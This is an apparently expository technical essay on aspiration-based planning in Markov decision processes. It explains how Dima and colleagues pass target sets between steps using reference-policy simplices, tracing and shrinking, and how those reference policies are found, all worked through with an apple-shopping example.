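When the target lies outside an action's interval, clipping puts the action target at one end, and the planner then has to act as a pure minimizer or maximizer from there on. This happens to the shopper who mixes staying with walking, because the market target of 3 is the lowest one possible. The planner can reduce this effect by using less extreme bounds. Dumas proves that rescaling stays consistent for any lower and upper bounds that enclose the action values, whichever policies they come from.

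A simpler idea is to use the same relative position λ in every state throughout the episode. Dumas tried this first because it requires only a small change to a standard learning algorithm. But the expected total doesn't depend on λ in any simple way. In the shopping problem, it is 3 + 3λ apples from the market and λ · (3 + 3λ) from home. A target of 2.5 is 5/12 of the way from 0 to 6, but setting λ to 5/12 yields only about 1.8 apples. The right value is about 0.54, and finding it requires solving the whole problem. In Dumas's example, the expected return is 20λ².

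An upper limit is easier to pass on than an exact target. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) treats the limit on expected cost as part of the state. If the limit falls between the expected costs of two neighbouring options on the trade-off curve, the policy mixes the two using the formula from step 3. It chooses the next limit together with the action, before the next state is known, so every successor gets the same limit. If apples were a cost with a limit of 2.5, the shopper could board the bus with a limit of 3.75 for whichever state comes next. If the bus fails, the limit goes unused, but an exact target of 3.75 would be impossible to meet. Exact targets therefore have to differ between successors.

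### Target intervals

Few users need an expected total of exactly 2.5 apples, and if anything from 2.25 to 2.75 will do, the planner can carry an interval forward instead of a number. For each action, it shifts the state's target interval as little as possible to fit it inside the action's achievable interval. If the target interval is too wide, the planner shrinks it to the width of the achievable interval. It then picks a₋, a₊ and the probability p as before, using the intervals' midpoints. After the action, it rescales both ends of the action's target interval to the next state.

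On the bus, the shopper's interval [2.25, 2.75] already fits into [2, 4]. Its ends lie 1/8 and 3/8 of the way along [2, 4], and the same relative positions at the market are 3.375 and 4.125. Multiplying these by two thirds gives 2.25 and 2.75 again.

Sliding and shrinking never make an action's target interval wider than the state's, and the guarantee depends on this. The planner ensures only that the expected total after each action falls somewhere in that action's interval, so the expected total for the mixture of the two actions falls somewhere in the weighted average of the two intervals. The planner chooses the mixing probability p so that this average has the same midpoint as the state's interval. The average's width is the weighted average of the two widths, so if neither action's interval is wider than the state's, the average isn't either, and it lies inside the state's interval.

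Suppose the planner broke the rule by allowing the interval [3, 4] for walking, and mixed walking with staying at home. The midpoints are 3.5 and 0, so the shopper would walk with probability 5/7, and the expected total could be anywhere from 2.14 to 2.86, both of which miss the target. With the rule, the interval for walking is [3, 3.5], the shopper walks with probability 10/13, and the expected total is between 2.31 and 2.69.

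The rest of the proof is the same as for a single number. If the expected future total from every successor lies in that successor's interval, then the expected total after the action lies between the averages of the intervals' ends, which are the ends of the action's own interval. So if the model is right and the initial interval lies inside the achievable one, the expected total falls inside the initial interval. A user who asks for 5 to 8 apples when at most 6 are achievable can first cut the request to [5, 6].

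The planner can also choose the odds without matching the midpoints. In the version that Dima and colleagues describe, it first picks any action, perhaps for its safety, and then a second action that pulls the average back the other way. It gives the first action the highest probability that keeps the mixture inside the target. If the shopper prefers to walk, the probability of walking is 0.786 instead of 0.769.

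The probability of choosing an action depends heavily on which second action it is mixed with. If the shopper wants an average of exactly 2.5 apples and mixes walking with taking the bus rather than with staying at home, the probability of walking is zero, because the bus already meets the target and any walking would push the average above it.

For a satisficer that wants at least 2.5 apples, the target interval is [2.5, 6], and matching the midpoints makes the planner aim for 4.25. Dima and colleagues point out that their planner can also stop being a satisficer partway through. It moves the interval as a whole and never widens it, so the market target after a bus ride is [3.5, 5.5] even though 6 apples are achievable there. A shopper with that target can no longer buy two packs for certain, although the original request would have allowed it.

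## How is a target set passed from step to step with several metrics?

The shopper can hit the centre of the aspiration square, 2.5 apples for 4 euros, with one lottery before leaving home, for example between staying, walking for two packs and walking for the premium pack. No target then has to be passed on, but each plan in the lottery is extreme from beginning to end, as with a single metric. The post that introduced the apple-shopping problem, *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, gives the example of a planner asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, who could get the average temperature right by randomizing between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

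A planner that prefers moderate actions has to update its target at each step. With one metric, it could keep the target's relative position in the achievable interval, but "relative position" has no clear meaning in a polygon. The lottery above reaches (2.5, 4), and so does the earlier one that sends the shopper by bus half the time. The same point can therefore be written as a weighted average of the achievable set's corners in at least two ways, which lead to different targets at the market.

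### Two conditions on the sets

Dima and colleagues begin with a general scheme that leaves the choice of sets open. On arriving in state s, the planner holds a state-aspiration E, a set of expected future totals inside the achievable set V(s). Once it has chosen an action a, it holds an action-aspiration Eₐ inside Q(s, a). Each change from one to the other has a condition attached:

- Choosing an action: the planner picks action-aspirations Eₐ and probabilities p(a) such that Σₐ p(a) · Eₐ ⊆ E.
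- Moving to the next state: it picks a state-aspiration E(s′) for every possible successor such that Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + E(s′) ) ⊆ Eₐ.

The sums are Minkowski sums, so the inclusions must hold for every choice of one point from each set. This condition is strict but necessary, because the planner guarantees only that the expected total from s′ will lie somewhere in E(s′), and its position may differ between successors.

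The guarantee is proved by working backwards, as with one metric. If the planner's expected total from every successor s′ is in E(s′), then by the second condition its expected total after action a is in Eₐ. By the first condition, its expected total from s is then in E. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the start.

As with intervals, the planner first reduces the user's target to its achievable part. Suitable sets then exist at every step. This follows from the backward recursion for achievable sets: every point of V(s) is an average of points from the sets Q(s, a), and every point of Q(s, a) is an average of Deltas plus points from the sets V(s′). If no larger sets work, the planner can shrink its aspirations to single points.

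### Passing on a single point

The single-point case has been studied separately. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies planners that maximize reward while keeping the expected future cost below a limit after every history they can reach, not just at the start. In its smallest example, the process begins in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and then moves to s₃, where action b earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1 and action a has no reward or cost. The limit allows no future cost from s₁ but up to 1 from s₂. A stationary policy, which looks only at the current state, earns nothing because it can't choose b in s₃ without also choosing it when the process began in s₁.

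A planner with a target does better. Its target for reward and cost is (0, 0) in s₁ and (γ, γ) in s₂. On reaching s₃ these become (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the planner chooses a in one case and b in the other and earns γ/2 on average. It doesn't have to store where it came from, because the target contains everything about the past that matters. However long the process runs, it stores only one vector, although the exact value may need more and more digits, so in practice the planner has to round.

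The same paper shows that carrying a target also makes the computation easier, even though it allows a richer class of policies. Finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy for such a problem is NP-hard, but a policy that carries a target and comes within any chosen tolerance of the optimum can be found in polynomial time.

*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) carries a target vector from step to step for a different purpose, imitation. The method describes each step by a vector of features, takes the discounted sum of these vectors over each demonstration, and averages the sums to get the target. The learner then looks for a policy with the same expected sum. In the paper's maze example, the features are the red, green and blue values of the current square. Demonstrations that stay mostly on the left, where the maze is green, give a target of about (0.5,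 3, 0.5) with a discount factor of 0.75. After each random outcome, the learner updates the vector so that it remains achievable and the average over outcomes still matches the target. If rounding errors push the vector out of the achievable set, the learner projects it back.

Both methods need the full achievable set for every state, or a close approximation of it. Brantley and colleagues say their implementation doesn't scale to large environments. Dima and colleagues replace the achievable sets with something much smaller and carry a set of vectors instead of a single vector.

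### Reference simplices

With d metrics, the method starts from d + 1 memoryless policies π₁, …, π_{d+1}, called the reference policies, and evaluates each of them in every state and after every action. The reference simplex of a state s is the convex hull of the d + 1 vectors V^{πᵢ}(s). The reference simplex of an action a in s is the convex hull of the vectors Q^{πᵢ}(s, a), the expected totals from taking a and then following πᵢ. Every point in these simplices can be achieved by choosing one of the reference policies at random with suitable probabilities and following it.

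The shopper needs three policies:

| Reference policy | From home | After taking the bus | From the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home; buy one pack if ever at the market | (0, 0) | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Walk and buy two packs | (6, 6) | (4, 5) | (6, 6) |
| Walk and buy the premium pack | (3, 6) | (2, 5) | (3, 6) |

Each column lists the corners of a triangle. The triangle after walking is the same as the one at the market. The first policy stays at home and never reaches the market, but the purchase it would make there supplies the third corner of both the market triangle and the bus triangle. None of the three policies takes the bus, but the table includes the middle column because the planner evaluates every action, even those that no reference policy would choose.

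The home triangle has sides e = a, e = 2a and e = 6. It contains the aspiration square but leaves out one corner of the achievable set, (2, 5). The three reference policies above are taken as given here, and finding reference policies whose simplex contains the target is a separate problem.

Leaving out the corner lets the planner store only three vectors per state. With five metrics it would store six, instead of the hundreds of thousands of corners in the example with 50 stalls.

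### Tracing a point

In a simplex each point has only one set of weights, so the ambiguity disappears. Take a point e in the reference simplex of action a and find the weights λᵢ with e = Σᵢ λᵢ · Q^{πᵢ}(s, a). The tracing map sends e to the point with the same weights in the successor's simplex:

ρₛ′(e) = Σᵢ λᵢ · V^{πᵢ}(s′)

If the planner uses ρₛ′(e) as its new target, the average comes out right. To see this, put the traced points into the expectation over successors and swap the order of the sums:

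Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + ρₛ′(e) )
= Σᵢ λᵢ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + V^{πᵢ}(s′) )
= Σᵢ λᵢ · Q^{πᵢ}(s, a) = e

The swap works because the weights sum to 1 and are the same for every successor. The last line uses the Bellman equation of each reference policy. With one metric, the reference policies are the minimizer and the maximizer, the weights are 1 − λ and λ, and tracing reduces to the rescaling rule from the previous section.

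For the shopper on the bus, the centre of the square has weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4:

½ · (2, 3) + ¼ · (4, 5) + ¼ · (2, 5) = (2.5, 4)

The same weights at the market give

½ · (3, 3) + ¼ · (6, 6) + ¼ · (3, 6) = (3.75, 4.5)

If the bus fails, the episode ends, and the three reference policies and the traced point all have a future total of (0, 0). The shopper pays the fare either way and reaches the market with probability ⅔, so the expected total is (0, 1) + ⅔ · (3.75, 4.5) = (2.5, 4), as required.

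### Why not trace the whole set?

With more than one metric, doing the same with every point of the aspiration set and using the image as the next aspiration can break the guarantee. The post *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, an early sketch of the method for several metrics, took this approach, mapping the corners of one simplex to the corners of the next and rescaling the whole set accordingly.

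Suppose a household takes an action that leads with equal probability to an orchard that gives away up to four apples or to a charity box that takes up to four euros. The household wants to give one euro for every apple it gets, and any amount up to one of each on average is acceptable. Its aspiration is therefore the line segment of points (t, t) with t between 0 and 1. The reference policies are "no apples, no donation", "four apples, no donation" and "no apples, four euros". Their expected totals for this action are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

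The point (t, t) has weights 1 − t, t/2 and t/2, so it traces to 2t apples at the orchard and 2t euros at the box. These average to (t, t), so tracing a single point works. But if the planner traces the whole segment, its aspiration becomes "anything from 0 to 2 apples" at the orchard and "anything from 0 to 2 euros" at the box. It could then take two apples at the orchard and put nothing in the box. Both choices respect the new aspirations, but the expected total is (1, 0), an apple without payment. The possible averages fill the whole unit square, while the user asked only for its diagonal.

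The aspiration linked the number of apples in one branch to the number of euros in the other, and tracing the whole set removes that link. This cannot happen with a single metric, because the endpoints of the successors' intervals average to the endpoints of the action's interval.

### Shifting and shrinking

Dima and colleagues trace only one anchor point e, for which they use the average of the corners of Eₐ. Around the traced point they place an unrotated, unscaled copy of the set:

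Xₛ′ = ρₛ′(e) + (Eₐ − e)

Here Eₐ − e is the set shifted so that its anchor is at the origin. As shown above, the Deltas and traced points average to e in expectation. The remaining term is an average of identical copies of Eₐ − e, which for a convex set equals Eₐ − e. The total is e + (Eₐ − e) = Eₐ, so the set is not enlarged.

If the copy sticks out of the successor's reference simplex, parts of it may not be achievable, so the planner multiplies Eₐ − e by the largest factor r between 0 and 1 that makes the copy fit. Such a factor always exists, since r = 0 leaves just the traced point. Shrinking preserves the inclusion because Eₐ − e is convex and contains the origin, so the shrunk version lies inside the original. A variant cuts off the protruding parts instead, which keeps the sets larger but complicates their shapes. The planner can also wait until it knows which successor has occurred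 and do the calculation only for that one.

At the orchard, the anchor (½, ½) traces to one apple. A copy of the diagonal segment doesn't fit there, because no money can be gained or lost, so it shrinks to the single point (1, 0). The aspiration at the box likewise shrinks to (0, 1). The planner must average exactly one apple at the orchard or exactly one euro at the box, so the expected total is (½, ½). It gives up all its slack to get the guarantee.

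For the shopper on the bus, the copy of the square around (3.75, 4.5) is [3.5, 4] × [4.25, 4.75], which fits inside the market triangle without shrinking. If the bus fails, the aspiration is the point (0, 0). Averaged over both outcomes and with the fare added, these sets guarantee an expected total of 2.33 to 2.67 apples for 3.83 to 4.17 euros. This range is two thirds as wide as the original square in each direction.

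Here the method is more conservative than necessary. Tracing the whole square would give [3.375, 4.125] × [4.125, 4.875] at the market, which averages back to exactly the original square. This is safe only because the shopper has nothing left to decide when the bus fails, so no choice in that branch can conflict with the one made at the market.

### Choosing an action

In the step before, from a state to its actions, the planner sets the probabilities itself. As with intervals, Dima and colleagues let it pick one action freely and mix in others to bring the average back on target. For a state-aspiration E with centre x, the steps are:

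1. Draw a line segment from x to each corner of the state's reference simplex. The directional action set of a corner contains the actions whose own reference simplex touches that segment.
2. Pick one candidate action from each directional set, by any method, and one extra candidate a₀ from all actions.
3. Move a copy of E along the segment until it fits into the candidate's reference simplex, shrinking it no more than necessary. For a₀, move it towards the centre of the action's own simplex.
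4. Find probabilities for the d + 2 candidates that keep the weighted sum of their action-aspirations inside E and make the probability of a₀ as large as possible.
5. Draw one candidate with these probabilities and keep its action-aspiration.

Step 4 is a linear program because the inclusion in E is a list of linear inequalities in the probabilities. Whichever direction a₀ shifts the average, the directional sets contain actions that can shift it back.

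At home, with the square as state-aspiration, the directional sets are as follows.

| Corner of the home triangle | Actions in its directional set |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Stay, bus |
| (6, 6) | Walk, bus |
| (3, 6) | Walk, bus |

The bus is in all three sets because its triangle contains the centre of the square, where all three segments begin. The whole square fits inside the bus triangle, with the square's corner at (2.75, 3.75) on the triangle's edge. So if a₀ is the bus, its action-aspiration is the original square, the linear program can give the bus probability 1, and the shopper takes it.

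If a₀ is walking, the result is less tidy. The copy of the square slides towards (4, 5), the centre of the walking triangle, and first fits at [3, 3.5] × [4.25, 4.75]. That is too many apples, so the shopper needs a counterweight. Suppose the candidates from the directional sets are staying, for the corner (0, 0), and walking for the other two corners. The copy that moves towards (3, 6) has to shrink all the way to that point, since the triangle is too narrow there to hold anything larger. The linear program gives these probabilities:

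- Walk, with the target [3, 3.5] × [4.25, 4.75]: 7/11, about 64%
- Walk, with the target (3, 6), which means buying the premium pack: about 17%
- Stay at home: about 19%

At the centre of its action-aspiration, the freely chosen walk costs about 1.4 euros per apple, while the household's order works out at 1.6. Staying adds zero apples for zero euros, so mixing it in leaves the ratio unchanged. To balance the walk, the planner also has to add some apples that cost more than 1.6 euros each. Counting both versions, the shopper walks on about 81% of trips.

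As with one metric, choosing the wrong candidate can rule out the free choice. If the candidate for the corner (0, 0) had been the bus instead of staying, the program would have to set the probability of walking to zero.

### Why the linear program has a solution

A directional set is never empty, assuming πᵢ is deterministic. The corner V^{πᵢ}(s) of the state's simplex is then also a corner of the simplex for the action that πᵢ takes in s, so that action belongs to the set. Every candidate also has an action-aspiration, because its simplex touches the segment at some point and the copy of E can be shrunk to that point if necessary.

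We still have to show that some probabilities satisfy the inclusion. Let vᵢ be the corner V^{πᵢ}(s), and let zᵢ be the shift that moved the copy of E towards it. Each zᵢ points from x towards vᵢ, so zᵢ = cᵢ · (vᵢ − x) with cᵢ ≥ 0. If some cᵢ is zero, that copy didn't have to move, so its action-aspiration lies inside E and the planner can take the corresponding action with probability 1, as with the bus.

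Otherwise all the cᵢ are positive. The centre x lies in the state's simplex, so it is a weighted average of the corners with some weights λᵢ, and Σᵢ λᵢ · (vᵢ − x) = 0. Choose pᵢ proportional to λᵢ / cᵢ. Then

Σᵢ pᵢ · zᵢ = 0

because the factors cᵢ cancel. Every action-aspiration lies inside E + zᵢ, as shrinking only removes points. Since E is convex, the weighted sum of the sets E + zᵢ is E + Σᵢ pᵢ · zᵢ, which is E. So the probabilities pᵢ for the directional candidates, with p₀ = 0, satisfy the inclusion, and the program can only improve on them by raising p₀.

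The proof requires the aspiration's centre x to lie in the reference simplex V^R(s) for every state s the planner reaches. Shifting and shrinking puts each new aspiration inside the successor's simplex, so only the user's original target needs checking.

### The shopper at the market

If the bus arrives, the state-aspiration is [3.5, 4] × [4.25, 4.75]. Each purchase leads to a single point, a corner of the market triangle, so each directional set contains exactly one action. The action-aspirations are the points (3, 3), (6, 6) and (3, 6), and the planner has to find probabilities for which the weighted average of these points lies in the state-aspiration.

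To hit the centre (3.75, 4.5) exactly, the shopper would need the traced weights, one pack with probability 1/2 and the other two purchases with probability 1/4 each. The slack allows more. Say the household would rather carry a small bag, and a₀ is buying one pack. Every other purchase costs three euros more, so expected spending at the market is 3 euros plus three times the probability of not buying one pack. The lower limit of 4.25 euros makes that probability at least 5/12, and the shopper can buy one pack with probability at most 7/12. The same calculation for the other purchases gives:

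| Freely chosen purchase | Probability with an exact target | Largest probability in the square |
|---|---|---|
| One pack | 1/2 | 7/12 |
| Two packs | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Premium pack | 1/4 | 5/12 |

If the probability of one pack is 7/12, one valid choice for the others is 1/4 for two packs and 1/6 for the premium pack. The expected total is then (3.75, 4.25) at the market and (2.5, 3.83) for the whole trip, which is inside the original square. The cautious copy limits the probability of one pack to 7/12, whereas tracing the whole square at the bus step would have allowed 5/8.

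With the exact weights at the market, the stepwise plan has the same expected total as the lottery at the start of this section, (2.5, 4). It also gives the same distribution of apples: none on a third of trips, three on half of them and six on the rest. But the household pays either 0 or 6 euros under the lottery, and 1, 4 or 7 euros with equal probability under the stepwise plan. This lowers the variance of spending from 8 to 6, a modest improvement that the planner did not aim for.

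### What can guide the free choice

Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for picking candidates. To reduce variance, the planner can prefer actions whose action-aspiration stays close to the state-aspiration, or it can compute the variance of the final total with a Bellman-style recursion. Another criterion measures how far the agent's behaviour differs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

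The least familiar criterion is the disordering potential of a state, which is the largest entropy, or unpredictability, that the agent could produce in the rest of the episode if it tried or malfunctioned. It obeys the recursion H(s) = log Σₐ exp H(s, a), where H(s, a) is the entropy of the transition plus the average potential of the successor states. At the market the agent makes one of three purchases and the episode ends, so the potential is log 3, or about 1.10. Walking always leads to the market, so it has the same value. Staying has 0, and the bus has about 1.37 because it is uncertain whether the agent will arrive. A planner that weighted this criterion heavily would tend to prefer walking to the bus, even though the bus meets the target by itself.

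Dima and colleagues advise against taking the action with the best score, since that would reintroduce maximization. They combine the criteria into one loss and draw actions at random, with lower-loss actions more likely. They think choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself some protection, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

Criteria that look ahead, such as the variance of the final total, depend on what the planner will do later, but the procedure above only samples its actions. The supplement to the paper therefore gives a version that computes the full probability distribution over actions. Going through every combination of candidates would take up to |A|^{d+2} linear programs, which is 81 for the shopper and ten million for ten actions and five metrics. The supplement's version needs only one because it first averages the action-aspirations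 in each direction.

### When a triangle collapses

The paper assumes that every reference simplex is nondegenerate, meaning that it has the full dimension d. It argues that this is almost surely true if there are enough actions with enough possible consequences. The shopping problem is too small for that. The simplex for staying at home is the single point (0, 0), and the simplices for each purchase at the market and for the end of the episode are also single points.

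The weights are not unique in these cases. Any three weights that sum to 1 express (0, 0) as an average of three copies of (0, 0), so the tracing map is not well defined. This is harmless for the shopper, because each of these actions ends the episode and every choice of weights traces to the same future total of (0, 0).

Non-unique weights would also be harmless in general for a single point. The proof that tracing preserves a point needs only one set of weights that reproduces e and that the planner applies to every successor. A planner could therefore fix any rule for choosing among the possible weights, as long as the choice doesn't depend on which successor occurred. If it did, the branches would no longer average to e. The same kind of mismatch let the household get its free apple at the orchard.

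### What each step costs

Before the episode, the planner evaluates d + 1 policies, where d is the number of metrics. This takes time proportional to the number of possible state-action-successor transitions. During the episode, the time per step does not depend on the number of states. If the aspiration set is a simplex, Dima and colleagues bound the time for choosing an action by the order of d⁴ · |A| · L, and the time for passing the aspiration on to the next state by the order of d³ · L, where L measures the precision of the arithmetic. Doubling the number of metrics would multiply these bounds by 16 and 8. Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024) contains a Python implementation.

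For other shapes, the bounds also depend on the number of corners of the aspiration set. Separate lower and upper limits on ten metrics, for example, define a box with 20 sides but 1,024 corners. So the paper's description, "polynomial in the number of metrics", holds for simplices but not automatically for the boxes that most users would probably write down.

With shrinking, a planner can get around this. All its action-aspirations are shifted and shrunk copies of one shape, so their weighted sum is another such copy. Take a side of E with outward direction n, at distance b from the centre. The sum stays behind that side exactly when

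n · Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ + b · Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ ≤ b

where zᵢ is the shift and rᵢ the shrinking factor of candidate i. This is one linear inequality per side, 20 for the box, and the planner never has to list the corners. The variant that cuts off protruding parts loses this advantage, because every cut can add up to d + 1 new sides.

The method also doesn't depend on the units. Counting money in cents, or replacing the metric "euros" with "euros minus apples", changes neither the weights nor the inclusions, so the shopper would behave the same way. Only the search for reference policies and criteria such as total variance depend on how the user scales the metrics.

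## How are the reference policies found, and what do they leave out?

A planner with d metrics needs d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals surround its target. Dima and colleagues search for policies whose expected totals lie around a single point x and stop as soon as some of these totals enclose it, which avoids computing every corner of the achievable set.

### Aiming at the far side

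The planner first needs an achievable point x inside the target set, which it can find by binary search. It then picks an arbitrary direction y₁ in the space of metrics and repeats these steps for k = 1, 2, …:

1. Build a deterministic policy whose expected total vₖ lies, as nearly as possible, in direction yₖ from x.
2. Once there are at least d + 1 totals, use a linear program to check whether some weighted average of them equals x. If so, stop. The solver returns an average of d + 1 totals, and their policies become the reference policies.
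3. Otherwise, compute eₖ, the vector of length 1 that points from vₖ towards x.
4. Use the average of e₁, …, eₖ as the next direction.

If all the totals so far lie on one side of x, this average points towards the other side, where the missing policy's total must lie.

For step 1, the planner works backwards from the end of the episode. In each state it picks the action for which the vector

z(s, a) = Q(s, a) − ℓ(s) / (ρ(s) + ℓ(s)) · x

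makes the smallest angle with yₖ. Here ρ(s) is the smallest number of steps from the start to s, and ℓ(s) is the largest number of steps still to come. The planner doesn't yet know what the earlier steps will collect, so it assumes that the total builds up evenly over time. At the market one of two steps remains, so half of the target is still to come.

Suppose the shopper's target is x = (2.5, 4) and the first direction is (0, 1), meaning more euros:

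| Try | Direction | Choice at the market | Choice at home | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | Premium pack | Walk | (3, 6) |
| 2 | (−0.24, −0.97) | One pack | Bus | (2, 3) |
| 3 | (0.10, −0.04) | One pack | Walk | (3, 3) |

With weights 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, these totals average to (2.5, 4), so the search ends after three tries, the fewest possible with two metrics.

The backward pass doesn't always find the policy with the smallest angle. Suppose the first direction is (1, 0), meaning more apples. The planner compares the purchases at the market with its assumed remaining target of (1.25, 2). One pack is 30° off the desired direction and two packs are 40° off, so it chooses one. Walking then gives (3, 3), which is 63° off as seen from x, while walking and buying two packs would have been only 30° off. The planner assumed that the shopper would reach the market with 1.25 apples,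 but the shopper has none.

Dima and colleagues argue that the choice of directions keeps the search from finding the same total twice in a row. This doesn't prove that the search ends, and they could not prove any bound on the number of tries. The weighted-sum queries used earlier to test a target are proven to end. Those queries produced the three reference policies for the shopper's square in the previous section.

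### Where 2d + 1 comes from

Dima and colleagues tested how many tries the search needs on random decision trees with 10 steps. Each state had two actions, and each action had two possible successors, so a tree had about a million endings. They drew the transition probabilities at random, and every Delta uniformly between 0 and 1 in each metric. The target was 5 in every metric. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from 1 to 8, and the average number of tries was always below 2d + 1, or 17 tries for eight metrics. They regard two actions as roughly a worst case, because a planner with so few options cannot steer precisely in a given direction.

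A search takes 2d + 1 tries on average to enclose x if each try gives a random total, with every direction from x equally likely. J. G. Wendel worked out in 1962 the probability that k such totals enclose x. Each total is as likely to lie on one side of x as directly opposite, so once the lines through x on which the totals lie are fixed, there are 2ᵏ equally likely arrangements. In the plane, the totals fail to enclose x when they all lie on one side of some line through it. This happens in 2k of the arrangements, so three totals enclose x with probability 1 − 6/8 = 1/4.

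For any d, *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) writes Wendel's formula as a coin-tossing probability. The chance that k totals fail to enclose x equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. So the number of tries, minus one, has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get d heads. Getting d heads takes 2d tosses on average, so the search takes an average of 2d + 1 tries.

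Wendel's formula is an upper limit on the chance of enclosing a point with independent draws from any continuous distribution, according to a theorem by Wagner and Welzl cited in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021). The draws reach this limit only if every line through the point (or every plane, with three metrics) has half of the distribution on each side. So the experiments suggest that aiming helps at least a little.

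The experiments also used an easy target. Ten steps with an average Delta of 0.5 add up to 5, so the target was about what a planner acting at random would get. A target near the edge of the achievable set is harder because few policies lie beyond it. Hayakawa and colleagues measure this with α, the smallest share of draws that fall on one side of any line through the target. They prove that a 50% chance of enclosing the target takes at least 1/(2α) draws and at most about (3d + 1)/α, which is between 50 and 700 draws for two metrics if α is 1%. A search that aims at the sparse side should need far fewer, but the experiments on random trees didn't test targets near the edge. Linear growth in d is therefore a conjecture, which Dima and colleagues limit to "sufficiently well-behaved random environments".

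### What a simplex leaves out

The triangle from the previous section covers 9 of the achievable set's 10.5 units of area, and no triangle inside the set is larger. The part it leaves out, next to the corner (2, 5), includes the target of 2 apples for 4.75 euros. The shopper can achieve this target by always taking the bus, then buying the premium pack seven times out of eight and a single pack otherwise. A planner restricted to the triangle can't aim for it, because every point in the triangle costs at most two euros per apple.

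The planner can still reach the target by running a new search around it. Starting from the direction (1, 0), the search finds (3, 3), (2, 5) and (0, 0), and the triangle they form contains (2, 4.75).

The more lasting loss is in the planner's freedom during the episode. The search stops once its simplex encloses the target, and the angle does not depend on distance, so the search does not favor large simplices. The triangle it found for (2.5, 4) has an area of only 1.5, a seventh of the achievable set's area, and leaves out one corner of the aspiration square. Under all three of the triangle's policies, the agent buys three apples whenever it reaches the market, so a planner that uses them can never buy two packs.

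In this case the narrow triangle also makes the trips steadier. A lottery over its three policies brings home three apples on five trips in six and none on the others. The variance of spending is 3, compared with 6 for the stepwise plan in the previous section. This is luck, because the search doesn't consider variance.

With more metrics, even the best simplex can leave out most of the set. Suppose a planner has d independent yes-or-no decisions, each of which changes only its own metric by one unit. The achievable set is then a cube with 2ᵈ corners. Nevskii (2024), in *Geometric Estimates in Linear Interpolation on a Cube and a Ball*, lists the largest simplex that fits inside a cube for up to 12 dimensions. The table compares some of these values with the largest simplex inside a ball:

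| Metrics | Largest share of a cube | Largest share of a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 33% | 12% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 0.14% | 0.003% |

Gorodzha, Hoehner and Kur (2026), in *Approximating the Euclidean Ball by Polytopes*, cite Macbeath's 1951 theorem that, for any number of corners, no convex set is harder than the ball to fill with a polytope inside it. The best simplex in any achievable set therefore covers at least the share in the right-hand column. Galicer, Merzbacher and Pinasco (2017), in *The minimal volume of simplices containing a convex body*, give a general lower bound on this share of (c/√d)ᵈ for a constant c. This bound shrinks faster than exponentially as d grows. When a planner makes a single choice among d + 1 actions, its achievable set is usually a simplex, so the best simplex covers all of it.

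Measuring by volume overstates the loss, because small reductions in each dimension multiply. The simplex that fills 0.14% of an eight-dimensional cube has the same volume as a cube with sides 44% as long.

Storing a few more policies would not help much in the worst case. According to Gorodzha and colleagues, a polytope inside a ball fills only an exponentially small share of the ball's volume if the number of corners grows polynomially with d. They show that far fewer corners are enough if some may lie outside the ball, but a planner can't use this because no policy attains a total outside the achievable set. With more than d + 1 policies, the weights would also no longer be unique, so tracing would not be well defined. It is probably better to search for a new simplex for each new target.

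### The search depends on the units

The units of the metrics don't affect whether a target is met or what share of the achievable set a simplex covers. The share stays the same because, as Galicer and colleagues note, linear maps preserve ratios of volumes. But the units can affect the search for the reference policies, because it uses angles, which change when we stretch one axis and not the other.

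Suppose the first direction is (1, 1), which means one unit of money for every apple. With money in euros, the search first finds the policy of taking the bus and buying two packs. In cents, money values are a hundred times larger, and it first finds the policy of walking and buying one pack. Either unit is legitimate, but the choice could give the planner different reference policies and so change its behavior. Dima and colleagues point out that the search is invariant only under orthogonal transformations, which rotate or mirror the space of metrics.

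A user could divide each metric by the width of its achievable range before the search, so that the units no longer matter. Finding each width requires solving two planning problems. The search would still depend on which metrics the user chose, and it could find different policies if the user replaced "euros" with "euros minus apples".

### The cost compared with learning under convex constraints

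A planner without a model of its environment has to learn its policies by trial and error, so each try in the search requires a full learning pass. Dima and colleagues compare the amount of learning this requires with that of the method by Miryoosefi and colleagues, which also looks for a policy with expected returns in a convex set.

That method treats the problem as a repeated game. In each round, one player chooses weights for the metrics that penalize the current distance from the target set. The other player then learns a policy that does well under those weights. After T rounds, the method returns a lottery that gives all T policies equal probability. If the set is achievable, the lottery's expected return is at most

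(B/(1−γ) + ε₁) / √T + ε₀ + 2ε₁

from the set, where B bounds the length of the measurement vector at each step, ε₀ is the error in learning a policy and ε₁ the error in estimating its returns. This bound applies to cones, and other convex sets have a larger constant.

With B = 1, γ = 0.9 and perfect learning, getting within 0.1 of the set takes up to 10,000 rounds, and getting within 0.05 takes up to 40,000. In general, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. If Dima and colleagues' conjecture is right, their search needs about 2d + 1 passes for d metrics, or five for two metrics, whatever the desired accuracy.

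The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets a worst-case guarantee against a conjecture about the average case. In practice, Miryoosefi and colleagues' method needs far fewer passes than their bound allows. It stores every policy it finds with its estimated returns, and learns a new one only if no stored policy is good enough for the current weights. In their grid world, the method met its limits on safety and reward after about 8,000 steps in the environment, too few for even one episode in each of the 10,000 rounds above. It also handled 66 quantities at once. For that many metrics, the simplex method would need 67 reference policies, and Dima and colleagues tested their search only up to eight.

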